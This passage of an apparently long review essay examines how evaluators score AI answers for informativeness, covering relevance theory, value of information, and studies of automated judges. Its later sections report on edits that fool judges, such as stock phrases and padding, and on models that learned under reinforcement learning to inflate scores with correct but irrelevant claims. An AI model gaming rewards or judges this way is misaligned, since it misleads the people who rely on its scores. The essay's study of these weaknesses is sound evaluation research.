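An evaluator can instead give every model the same word limit, so that each useless sentence takes the place of a useful one. Zarei and colleagues set a target of 10% of each article's length, and a program sent each summary back for revision until its word count was within a tenth of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of the decided comparisons, down from 74%.

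When the summaries were nearly equal in length, the judges' verdicts depended heavily on which came first. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the two and didn't allow a tie, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. In most cases, the judge tended to favor whichever summary was next to the article. Letting judges declare a tie, and having them assess each criterion before deciding, reduced these changes by 44% to 65%. A word limit therefore works best when the judge can also say that neither answer is better. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and any limit long enough to explain a war leaves plenty of room for padding in an answer about a bridge.

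## Whose knowledge and purposes decide what is trivial

Whether a sentence in an answer is padding depends partly on who is reading, and a word limit doesn't determine it. Suppose the answer about the bridges adds, "Bridge 5 is the one beside the station." A local driver learns nothing from this, but a visitor who doesn't know how the city numbers its bridges needs it to use the rest of the answer.

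Each scoring method assumes something about what the reader already knows. Core drops the sentence for both drivers if the evaluator's list of obvious claims implies it. A measure of uncertainty gives it 0 bits for the local and 3 bits for a visitor who thinks bridge 5 is equally likely to be in any of eight places, but someone has to supply those probabilities. GEM-S gives it little credit if the synopsis already locates the bridge. A question set gives it credit only if whoever wrote the questions asked where bridge 5 is. Human raters would probably call it informative if they came from elsewhere and padding if they lived nearby.

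### What a conversation takes for granted

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in a conversation expect each contribution to suit their shared purpose at that moment. His two maxims of quantity are that speakers should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. His maxim of relation is "Be relevant." If someone repairing a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. A cook who is still mixing ingredients doesn't need an oven cloth yet, although it may be useful later.

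These maxims refer to purposes, so nobody can apply them to a sentence in isolation. Grice admitted that he was troubled by questions about what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. An evaluator who tells a language model to ignore irrelevant claims leaves those questions to the model.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a formal account of what participants in a conversation take for granted, and Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, builds on it. The common ground is the set of propositions that all the participants act as if they accept. The context set contains every possible situation that fits the common ground. When the participants accept an assertion, it joins the common ground, and the context set shrinks unless the common ground already implied the assertion.

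A person can know something that isn't part of the common ground. A driver, for example, may know where bridge 5 is without having given the chatbot any sign of it. If the chatbot then states the location, it adds to the common ground even though the driver learns nothing. To judge the chatbot fairly, an evaluator should therefore ask what it could have assumed about the driver, but measuring the benefit to the driver requires finding out what the driver actually knew.

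A remark can also shrink the context set without being relevant. Roberts says the question under discussion divides the context set into groups, one for each complete answer, and a relevant assertion helps choose among them. "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" rules out every other opening year but leaves all eight closures possible. Roberts describes remarks that don't bear on the question as poor strategy, even if they are "informative in the abstract."

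In Roberts's account, practical goals guide which questions people take up, and answering small questions is a way of answering larger ones. The driver asks which bridge is closed to decide which one to take. "Bridge 6 has a long queue" is irrelevant to the question as asked but relevant to that decision. Scoring answers against the larger question would give credit for mentioning the queue, but a question can also be too large. The largest question in Roberts's account is how things are in general, and every informative truth is relevant to it, so someone has to choose a level in between.

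### New truths that nobody wants

The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. The result is true, new and hard to get, yet it seems worthless. Like the obscure facts that get past Core, it would score well on surprisal alone, at about 20 bits if every count up to a million were equally likely.

Alvin Goldman regards true belief as the central aim of inquiry, but he limits this aim to "topics of interest" to exclude trivial truths. One truth he considers worthless, according to *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2008), is the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas. *Getting it Right* (Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm, 2012) reports that, for Goldman, a truth has value only if it answers a question that the inquirer, or the inquirer's society, wants answered.

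An answer can be nontrivial even if it serves an unusual interest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm give the example of whether an even number of people have visited the David Hume memorial. Hardly anyone would care, but someone with a large bet on the answer would. A benchmark that credits only what most people want to know would undervalue the answer to that person's question.

Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, discusses the view of Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch that every truth has some value, although other concerns usually outweigh it. Grimm replies that even an immortal reader would have no reason to count the 53 motes of dust on a library desk. This disagreement matters little for scoring answers, because even if every trivial truth has some value, reading it takes time that the person asking could spend on something better.

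Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, raises a more serious objection. People would rather learn how stars form than how far apart two grains of sand are, and this may be because the sentence about stars contains more truth. Philosophers often conclude instead that importance matters in addition to truth. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the swig, since one sentence can contain more truth than another. For example, "Affan has a daughter" could equally be counted as one truth or as two, that Affan has a child and that the child is female.

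This is a good argument against any score that treats extracted claims as equal units. But it doesn't show that interests are irrelevant, because the same sentence can be useful to one person and useless to another, and the amount of truth in it can't explain that difference.

Uninteresting claims still need to be true. In *Epistemic Normativity*, Grimm argues that people should take care over facts that don't interest them because someone else may rely on those facts. For example, whether the politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child matters to a biographer. McGrath and Fantl, in *Truth and epistemology*, describe a related dilemma in Sosa's work. A theory should explain why we evaluate beliefs as we do, without obliging anyone to form beliefs about phone numbers. This suggests that a score should give no credit for the correct opening year of bridge 5 but still penalize a wrong one.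 SAFE discards irrelevant claims before checking them, so it does not penalize errors in them.

Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, distinguishes practical usefulness from significance for understanding. Trivia can be useful in a pub quiz, but a significant truth gives a better grasp of how things are, much as a rough map of a whole region is better than a detailed map of one corner. A reader may be curious about the causes of a war without having any decision to make. An answer that lists thirty minor dates and omits the main causes would fail that reader, but a measure of practical usefulness wouldn't detect it.

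### Information that saves 30 minutes or nothing

Practical usefulness is easy to calculate for the drivers. Suppose each driver has already chosen a bridge. Getting stuck at a closed bridge delays a driver by 40 minutes, and a detour through a tunnel that is always open adds 10. Without information, a driver gives the chosen bridge a 1/8 chance of being closed. Driving on then adds 5 minutes on average, so it is better than the detour.

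"Bridge 5 is closed" carries 3 bits for every driver. It saves 30 minutes for a driver heading for bridge 5, who takes the detour and loses 10 minutes instead of 40. But it saves no time for a driver heading for bridge 2, who drives on as planned.

Decision theory defines the value of learning a statement s as

value(s) = U(best action given s) − U(original plan given s),

where U is the expected utility of an action for someone who has learned s. In minutes, that is −10 − (−40) = 30 for the driver heading for bridge 5, and zero for the one heading for bridge 2. In the early 2000s, the linguist Robert van Rooij used measures of this kind to analyze relevance in conversation, so that a statement is relevant to the extent that it helps the listener decide what to do.

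The table shows how many minutes each driver loses when bridge 5 is closed, assuming again that drivers trust any answer 90%.

| Answer | Heading for bridge 5 | Heading for bridge 4 | Heading for bridge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong (names bridge 4) | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The driver heading for bridge 5 gains 0.85 bits from the vague answer but saves no time. The answer raises the probability of a closure there to 22.5%, which makes the expected delay from driving on 9 minutes, still less than the detour. If the detour took 8 minutes, the same answer would save this driver 32 minutes. The wrong answer reduces every driver's information by 3.13 bits, but only the driver heading for bridge 4 loses time, by taking an unnecessary detour.

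A score based on usefulness should average the minutes saved over all the closures that were possible beforehand. Scoring the chatbot on a single day would be unfair, because the driver heading for bridge 2 had as much reason to ask as the one heading for bridge 5. If the chatbot is always right and the drivers know it, asking saves each of them 30 minutes one day in eight, or 3.75 minutes on average.

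Even then, more bits don't always mean more useful information. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that source A is at least as valuable as source B for every decision exactly when B is a coarser or noisier version of A. So naming the closed bridge is, on average, at least as useful as saying whether it is among bridges 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. But when neither source is a degraded version of the other, which one is more useful depends on the decision.

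Suppose one reliable source reports only whether bridge 5 is closed, and another reports only which half of the bridges includes the closed one. The first provides 0.54 bits on average and the second provides 1 bit. But the first saves the driver heading for bridge 5 an average of 3.75 minutes, while the second saves no time. If the closed bridge is one of 5 to 8, driving on and taking the detour both add 10 minutes on average, so knowing this doesn't help the driver choose.

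In practice, though, an evaluator rarely knows what the reader will do with an answer. Someone asking about the closure might be planning a parade rather than a drive. When the purpose is unknown, an evaluator can reasonably default to measuring bits, but that measure shouldn't override a purpose the user has stated.

### What people and models count as new

In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) tested a score that depends on what a discussion has already established. They define conversational information gain as how much a remark advances the group's understanding of its topic. They used 80 segments from ten televised debates and ten community discussions about the future of Durham.

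A language model splits each remark into claims and compares them with the same speaker's earlier claims, which it keeps in a running memory of the discussion. It adds new claims to the memory, revises an old claim if a new one contradicts or refines it, and ignores repetitions. Because it doesn't compare claims across speakers, the memory also grows when one speaker repeats another's point.

Human raters read the topic, a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding remarks, then rated the information gain of each new remark from 1 to 4. Their agreement was 0.59 for the debates and 0.57 for the community discussions on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Chen and colleagues had removed ten of the 88 raters for consistently disagreeing with the others, so agreement among unselected raters would probably be lower.

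A separate set of ratings covered each remark's novelty, relevance and breadth of implications. Novelty and relevance explained most of the perceived gain, and breadth added little. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the claims in each remark on the same three qualities, then tried different ways of combining the ratings. The overall score came closest to human judgments when the lowest of the three ratings determined it. This fits the sand example, where extreme novelty doesn't make up for irrelevance.

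The number of memory changes, counted only for relevant remarks, correlated with the human ratings at 0.726. The number of claims correlated at 0.713, and the number of tokens at 0.697. Tracking what people had already said therefore improved the prediction only slightly. These speakers had no reason to pad their remarks for a score, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well the measures would work if speakers padded deliberately.

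Context made a larger difference when GPT-5 did the rating. When Chen and colleagues removed all context except the topic, including the summary of the earlier discussion, GPT-5's novelty ratings for the debates changed by an average of 0.76 points on the four-point scale. Its relevance ratings changed by only 0.15. This is good evidence that a model's novelty ratings depend heavily on the background it receives, but it doesn't show that the model has the right background for a particular person.

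The summary also leaves out what people know but haven't said. A remark about local housing might be obvious to Durham residents but new to raters recruited online. Chen and colleagues didn't vary how much the raters knew about the topic, so their results can't show how ratings differ between experts and beginners.

Evaluators who use a language model as a stand-in reader also need to know whether its predictions favor informative remarks, as people's expectations do. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) takes its test sentences from earlier reading experiments. People usually find it easier to read that someone dug a hole with a shovel than with a fork. But if the text has introduced Mary as a surprising person, the version with the fork tends to become easier by the end of the sentence, because readers expect something worth mentioning.

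The word probabilities of nine language models didn't show this reversal. Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more likely, but "shovel" remained the more likely word. Liu and colleagues explain that a surprising person might use so many different odd tools that no single one becomes more likely than the shovel. A model's probabilities can therefore measure how hard a word is to predict without measuring whether it suits the conversation.

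Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better when Liu and colleagues asked them to rate how expected each ending was. They favored the fork when the text explicitly called Mary surprising. None favored the unusual ending in text-message conversations, where people expect a message to be worth sending even without such a cue. Some test sentences used word order to signal new information, as in "What she was digging the hole with was a fork." In 88% of the reasoning summaries for these sentences, the models concluded that the unusual ending didn't fit.

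Liu and colleagues also discuss earlier findings that people who read that John paid the cashier may infer that he usually doesn't, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. Language models didn't react to the redundancy. If automated judges have the same weakness, they could overlook trivial truths that would puzzle a human reader. The new experiments used short sentences about everyday events, so they don't establish how models judge long answers. Still, they suggest that an evaluator should tell an automated judge what the reader knows and wants, rather than rely on it to infer this.

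### When repeating the obvious helps

Grice doubted whether saying too much is a fault, since it might only waste time, but he also saw that unneeded information can mislead listeners who look for a reason behind it. In one example, someone reports that a friend is enjoying a new job at a bank and "hasn't been to prison yet." The remark may be true and completely unsurprising, but it makes the listener wonder about the friend's honesty.

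Some sentences are useful even though the reader already knows the information in them. A driver who heard yesterday that bridge 5 would be closed may still head for it out of habit. A reminder carries 0 bits if the driver could have correctly said whether the bridge was closed, but it can save 30 minutes. If it takes 5 seconds to read, it is worth including when it would stop more than one driver in 360 from forgetting. Safety warnings are justified in the same way, and they can prevent worse things than a delay. Grice acknowledged that treating conversation purely as an exchange of information is too narrow, because people also talk to influence what others do.

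Learners benefit from another kind of redundancy. Pritchard points out that someone can know an answer on authority without understanding why it is correct. A teacher might explain that 17 × 19 = (18 − 1)(18 + 1) = 324 − 1 = 323. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver would gain nothing from these steps, but a student could use the same method to work out 27 × 29.

This defense doesn't justify unlimited repetition. Suppose one driver in 100 would forget the closure, and a single reminder reaches 90% of those drivers. That reminder helps about one driver in 111, well above the threshold of one in 360. A second reminder can help at most the one driver in 1,000 who missed the first, so it isn't worth everyone's 5 seconds. "Cars cannot cross a closed bridge" would have to pass the same test, and it seems unlikely to change anyone's route.

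### Testing readers with different knowledge and purposes

An experiment could settle much of this dispute by varying what readers know and what they need. Researchers would recruit locals and visitors, test their knowledge of the bridges and randomly assign each person a route. Everyone would receive the direct answer, some with an extra sentence giving the landmark, a trivial truth, the opening year of bridge 5 or a reminder. Researchers would record reading times, route choices and ratings of how informative the answer was. Some participants would choose their route a day later, so forgetting could affect the result.

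If a fixed list of obvious claims is enough to decide what is trivial, each extra sentence should help locals and visitors about equally. If only the reader's uncertainty matters, a sentence should help anyone who lacked its information on the first test, whatever their route. If purpose matters too, people with the same gaps in their knowledge should benefit by different amounts depending on where they are going. If the reminder helps people who passed the first test, measures that give no credit for known facts miss something useful. The ratings would show whether readers can tell which sentences helped them.

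The results wouldn't determine how much weight to give each reader. Mentioning the station could save a few visitors half an hour but take every local a few seconds to read. A chatbot that has information about who is asking can mention the station only to visitors. But a benchmark that gives each answer a single score has to specify which readers it represents and in what proportions.

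## Whether agreement with human ratings protects a score from manipulation

Once a benchmark's designers have decided which readers it represents, they can compare its scores with those readers' ratings, which is how researchers usually validate automated judges. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a language model judged whether a predicted request would lead to the same edit as the user's real one. A person labeled 100 cases without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 93, and the paper concludes that the judge is valid. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) also treats agreement with expert labels as a central question for such judges.

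Checking a score against human ratings is reasonable when nobody is trying to raise the score, but it can fail to detect padding. Suppose several chatbots each answer the bridge question in one sentence. Factual precision is 100% for those that name bridge 5 and 0% for the rest, so it agrees perfectly with the drivers' ratings. If a chatbot then adds nine trivial truths to each answer, its wrong answers score 90%. The check would miss this because the sample contained only unpadded answers.

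Including padded answers in the sample helps only if the raters mark them down. Goldberg and colleagues' expert evaluators rated padded reviews above the originals, so a judge that matched those experts would reward padding too.

Some researchers therefore add a second requirement, that a score must not rise when someone edits a text without adding information. *Scoring Rules!* (Xu et al., August 2026) tests the same scores against both requirements.

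### Ratings, degradations and manipulations

The study covers seven datasets: three of peer reviews (two from university classes and one from the ICLR 2026 conference), two of summaries, and two of answers to questions, some of them medical. Four of the seven have numerical human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

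They then edited the texts and scored them again. A degradation removes information, so the average score should fall significantly. The six degradations were to:

- swap in a response to a different task
- delete every other sentence
- delete every other sentence and have a language model fill the gaps from what remains
- write a new response from weak context, such as a paper's abstract
- compress the text to about a tenth of its length
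- reverse its verdict

Each of the six manipulations changes the text without adding information, and a score fails the test if a manipulation raises it significantly. Five of them rephrase the text or change its tone. The other, meaningless elongation, is the most relevant here because it appends the same empty sentences to every text. Xu and colleagues had earlier used it to test GEM, adapting it from an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues.

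### Four choices behind an information score

GEM and TVD-MI both estimate how much information an answer shares with a reference answer. Scores of this kind depend on the ratio

r(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)),

which is how many times as often answer x and reference y occur together as they would if they were unrelated. Xu and colleagues show that a designer has four choices to make.

Scores can differ in how they measure information. Ordinary mutual information averages log r over real pairs, where r is how many times more likely a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. Total variation averages ½|r − 1| over shuffled pairs. Scores can also differ in how they are estimated. A direct estimate calculates r and puts it into the formula. A contrastive estimate, which Xu and colleagues call variational, scores a real pair and subtracts a term for a shuffled one. With total variation,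 the contrastive method only has to determine whether r is above 1, which is easier than estimating r itself.

The designer also decides whether to process the text as tokens, separate statements or a whole, and whether to use a model's token probabilities or a chatbot's replies to a question. Twelve combinations are workable, three of which already existed.

| Score | Measure | Estimate | Unit of text | Source of predictions |
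|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Mutual information | Direct | Tokens | Token probabilities |
| GPPM with GPT-4 ratings | Mutual information | Direct | Statements | Chatbot |
| TVD-MI | Total variation | Contrastive | Whole text | Chatbot |
| New statement-level score | Total variation | Contrastive | Statements | Chatbot |

The new score splits the reference into statements and asks a chatbot whether the answer supports each one. It then does the same with references for other tasks. The result is

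score = share of matched statements supported − share of unrelated statements supported.

In theory, reworking an answer can't increase the information it shares with the reference. A real score only estimates that information, so Xu and colleagues work out how much an error in the estimate could let a manipulation gain. Let ε be the largest gap between the average score and the true information, both for the original answers and for every kind of edited answer under consideration. Then

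average score after the edit
≤ information after the edit + ε
≤ information before the edit + ε
≤ average score before the edit + 2ε.

The middle step is the data-processing inequality. Suppose the true information is 0.40 before and after the edit, and the score is always within ε = 0.05 of it. The edit can then raise the score by at most 0.10, from 0.35 for the original answers to 0.45 for the edited ones.

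The bound is useful only when ε is small. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition, because the estimate has to be accurate even on strange texts written to fool it. They give no value for ε, and their correlations suggest that it can be large. For four of the 12 combinations, the scores for student reviews correlated negatively with the human grades on both datasets, though some of these correlations were close to zero.

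### The best judges of ordinary text were easy to fool

Xu and colleagues compared all 12 combinations with human ratings, then put three of them through the editing tests. They also tested four automated judges and three older scores. Two of the older scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU, count word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. The third, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words. The paper gives effect sizes for the older scores but not how many tests each one failed.

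| Score | Student reviews, first set | Student reviews, second set | Summaries | Medical answers | Degradations failed, of 37 | Manipulations failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
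| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level score | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | – | – |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | – | – |
| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – | – |

On every dataset, one of the four automated judges correlated best with human ratings, yet all four failed most of the manipulation tests. This is strong evidence that agreement with human ratings doesn't protect a score from manipulation. Among the information scores, GEM agreed best with people on student reviews, and the statement-level score agreed best on summaries and medical answers. The statement-level score also failed the fewest degradation tests, and neither it nor TVD-MI failed any manipulation tests.

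The comparison also suggests that how an evaluator uses a model matters more than which model it uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it supplied the yes-or-no replies for the statement-level score.

The new score resisted manipulation, but its correlation with human ratings was less than half of GPT-5-mini's on summaries and on the first set of student reviews. Xu and colleagues are generous in calling its agreement with people competitive. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a judge that rates the relevance of search results. Extra instructions made irrelevant insertions less likely to fool the judge but increased its average disagreement with human labels. Someone who only wants to compare finished answers might reasonably prefer the judge that agrees best with people.

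The older scores had larger faults. Adding meaningless text raised ROUGE-L by 0.48 standard deviations and BLEU by 0.41 on the first set of student reviews, though it lowered BLEU on summaries. Compressing conference reviews to about a tenth of their length raised BERTScore by 1.33 standard deviations.

Adding up the failures of the four judges shows which edits worked on them.

| Manipulation | What it does | Tests the judges failed |
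|---|---|---|
| Meaningless elongation | Appends the same empty sentences to every text | 7 of 28 |
| Rephrasing | Rewrites the text in a set style | 22 of 28 |
| Hedging | Makes every claim noncommittal | 20 of 20 |
| Exaggeration | Puts every claim in its strongest form | 19 of 20 |
| Favorable shift | Makes the text more positive | 8 of 12 |
| Unfavorable shift | Makes the text more negative | 7 of 12 |

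The judges resisted empty padding better than any other edit. Their seven failures were all on peer reviews. On the first set of student reviews, the largest rise in score was 0.30 standard deviations, from GPT-4o-mini. On one set of summaries, the padding lowered the two Claude judges' scores by 0.37 and 0.52.

Hedging and exaggeration change a text in opposite directions, yet both nearly always raised the judges' scores, probably because a language model rewrote the text in both cases. Some of those rises may be deserved. The rephrasing prompt let the model reorganize a review, and a better-organized review can be more useful even if it contains nothing new. That reasoning does not justify higher scores for elongated reviews.

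Rewriting from weak context was the hardest degradation to detect, and it accounts for all three of the statement-level score's failures. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.69 standard deviations on one set of questions and by 1.18 on the medical ones. For these datasets, however, the weak context can be the question itself. In that case, the "degraded" text is a new answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 and could be better than the original.

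### "The document discusses"

An edit can raise a score without looking like a good answer. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six scores that rate whether a summary is consistent with its source. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and settled on the sentence fragment "the document discusses." They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

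Four of the scores, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, were more than 0.2 points higher for these phrases alone than for the real summaries, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one hand-picked example, adding "The document discusses." after the claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49.

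Ramprasad and Wallace defend testing these scores on such odd inputs, even if nobody designed the scores for them, because researchers present the scores as suitable for any pair of document and summary. Their defense is convincing for a score that developers train against, since training can produce odd text.

The other two scores resisted manipulation. QuestEval did so partly because it is insensitive; it didn't respond meaningfully to corrected errors either. ChatGPT-DA, which asks GPT-4o-mini to rate consistency directly, did respond to corrections and hardly changed when the phrases were present. But when Ramprasad and Wallace altered the source to contradict well-known facts, ChatGPT-DA sometimes rated a factually true summary higher than one that matched the source. This error occurred in 3.1% of cases, while the reverse error occurred in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate.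 A judge that relies on its own knowledge might also give credit for trivial truths that the source doesn't contain.

Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made seven kinds of edit that should leave a summary's accuracy unchanged, and none of the six scores they tested was stable across all seven. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation in up to 35% of cases. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive wording raised the scores that 14 judges gave to incorrect math solutions. GPT-4o was the least affected, and its scores rose by up to 4.2%.

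### A rise too small to detect

Passing a manipulation test means only that researchers found no significant rise in the score. On the first set of student reviews, elongation raised GEM by 0.06 ± 0.05 standard deviations and the statement-level score by 0.05 ± 0.06, so GEM failed and the statement-level score passed despite nearly equal rises. TVD-MI passed on one set of summaries with a rise of 0.12 ± 0.13, twice GEM's rise on the reviews.

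Random variation makes the manipulation test easier to pass. A score that assigned random numbers would pass nearly every manipulation test and fail nearly every degradation test, because no edit would change it consistently. TVD-MI failed no manipulation tests but failed 15 degradation tests, so its record looks partly like noise. The statement-level score's record is more convincing because it did well on both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the chatbot's replies can obscure the results of either test.

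### True sentences are harder to discount than empty ones

None of the six manipulations adds a trivial truth about the topic. To see why this matters, suppose the statement-level score uses a reference with three statements: the city has eight bridges, bridge 5 is closed, and cars cannot cross a closed bridge. A reference for another city says it has 12 bridges, bridge 2 is closed, and cars cannot cross a closed bridge. We assume the chatbot counts a statement as supported only if the answer contains it.

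| Answer | Matched statements supported | Unrelated statements supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Direct, plus an empty sentence | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Padded | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Wrong padded | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

The empty sentence gains nothing because neither reference contains it, and the credit for the remark about cars cancels out. But mentioning the number of bridges doubles the correct answer's score and raises the wrong answer's score to that of the direct answer. A score could therefore pass every elongation test and still reward such padding whenever the reference contains it. The bound of 2ε doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to reworked answers.

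Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found such a difference in an exam scorer made by the company they work for. The exam asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, and the scorer combines a language model's ratings with a simpler statistical model. Repeating a whole answer lowered its score by 0.24 standard deviations. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged. Adding a stock promise to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental raised the average score by 0.16 standard deviations. Any student could memorize that promise, but it's on topic and sounds like the behavior the exam rewards.

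When Ramprasad and Wallace added a true but off-topic sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary, most of the scores rose, often by as much as when someone corrected the errors. QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA were again the exceptions.

### What a search could find

Xu and colleagues tested only tricks that were already known. When developers train a model against a score, they are in effect searching for edits that raise it, and they can find tricks that nobody has listed. Ramprasad and Wallace took a small step towards such a search when they found their phrase by examining high-scoring text.

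In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the same judge. Lengthening a model's answers raised their average score from 7.29 to 7.31 out of 10, while instructions optimized against the judge raised it to 7.93. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, but the score could still rise much further than the small effect of lengthening suggested.

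Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for edits that raise a score without adding relevant information. To cover trivial truths, such a test would need questions with known answers and a record of what the intended readers already know. Researchers could take a right answer and a wrong answer to each question and add one sentence of fixed length to each: an empty remark, a true statement on the topic that nearly all the readers already knew, or a new fact they needed. Only the new fact should raise the score, and a score too noisy to detect it would fail the test. The references should contain ordinary background, as real ones do, because it can let trivial truths raise the score.

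A language model would then search for the combination of already-known truths that raises the score most. The search would use one set of questions, and researchers would measure the gain on another. If the gain kept growing with more attempts, the result for a single fixed sentence would understate how much the score can be manipulated.

Researchers should also set a limit on the acceptable rise in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. With a limit of 0.03 standard deviations and a true rise of zero, the margin of error could be no more than 0.03. TVD-MI's margin on summaries was 0.13 with about 200 texts. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 0.03 would take about 19 times as many texts, or roughly 3,800.

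## What models do when trained to raise these scores

Unlike a search for edits, training changes the model itself, and therefore how it writes every answer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a scoring rule called the reward rates them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of questions, the model's habits reflect what scored well, including features that the designers didn't mean to reward.

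By 2023, most studies that trained models on preferences for helpful answers had reported longer outputs. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. On the set with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons, almost the same as the 58% to 63% for the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues point out that the longer answers were often more informative, but the models achieved most of the improvement without any reward for content.

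### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

A reward based on checked claims should be harder to satisfy with length alone. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested such a reward in detail:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

Here T is the number of claims VeriScore extracts from an answer, and S is the number it finds supported. The first term approximates factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to reward relevance. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

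An early experiment shows why the researchers added the third term. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said specific details weren't readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions, then used the reward to train it on 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's.

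| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

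The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and made 63% more supported claims than the original model, but the judge ranked its answers last. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had raised both figures by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This behavior emerged from the reward, whereas Jiang and colleagues had to tune models on examples of empty prose to get it.

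The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The researchers chose precision and relevance, without the detail term, for their main model. The 54.4% win rate is weaker evidence of relevance than it looks. Both W and the win rate come from a language model that compares the answer with the original model's, so training directly rewarded almost the same result that the test measured. No human readers rated the answers.

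Some of the differences between rows may also be due to chance, and the table gives no margins of error to check this. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which is probably too small an incentive to fully explain a fall of nearly seven points in the win rate.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also tried training on fixed pairs of answers, with the more precise answer treated as the better one. To keep the model from simply writing less, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%, so controlling length wasn't enough to keep the answers useful.

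### What ten filler claims are worth

The 1 in S / (T + 1) prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also gives models an incentive to make more claims. Amatya and colleagues show that the term equals precision multiplied by T / (T + 1), so at any given precision it rises with the number of claims.

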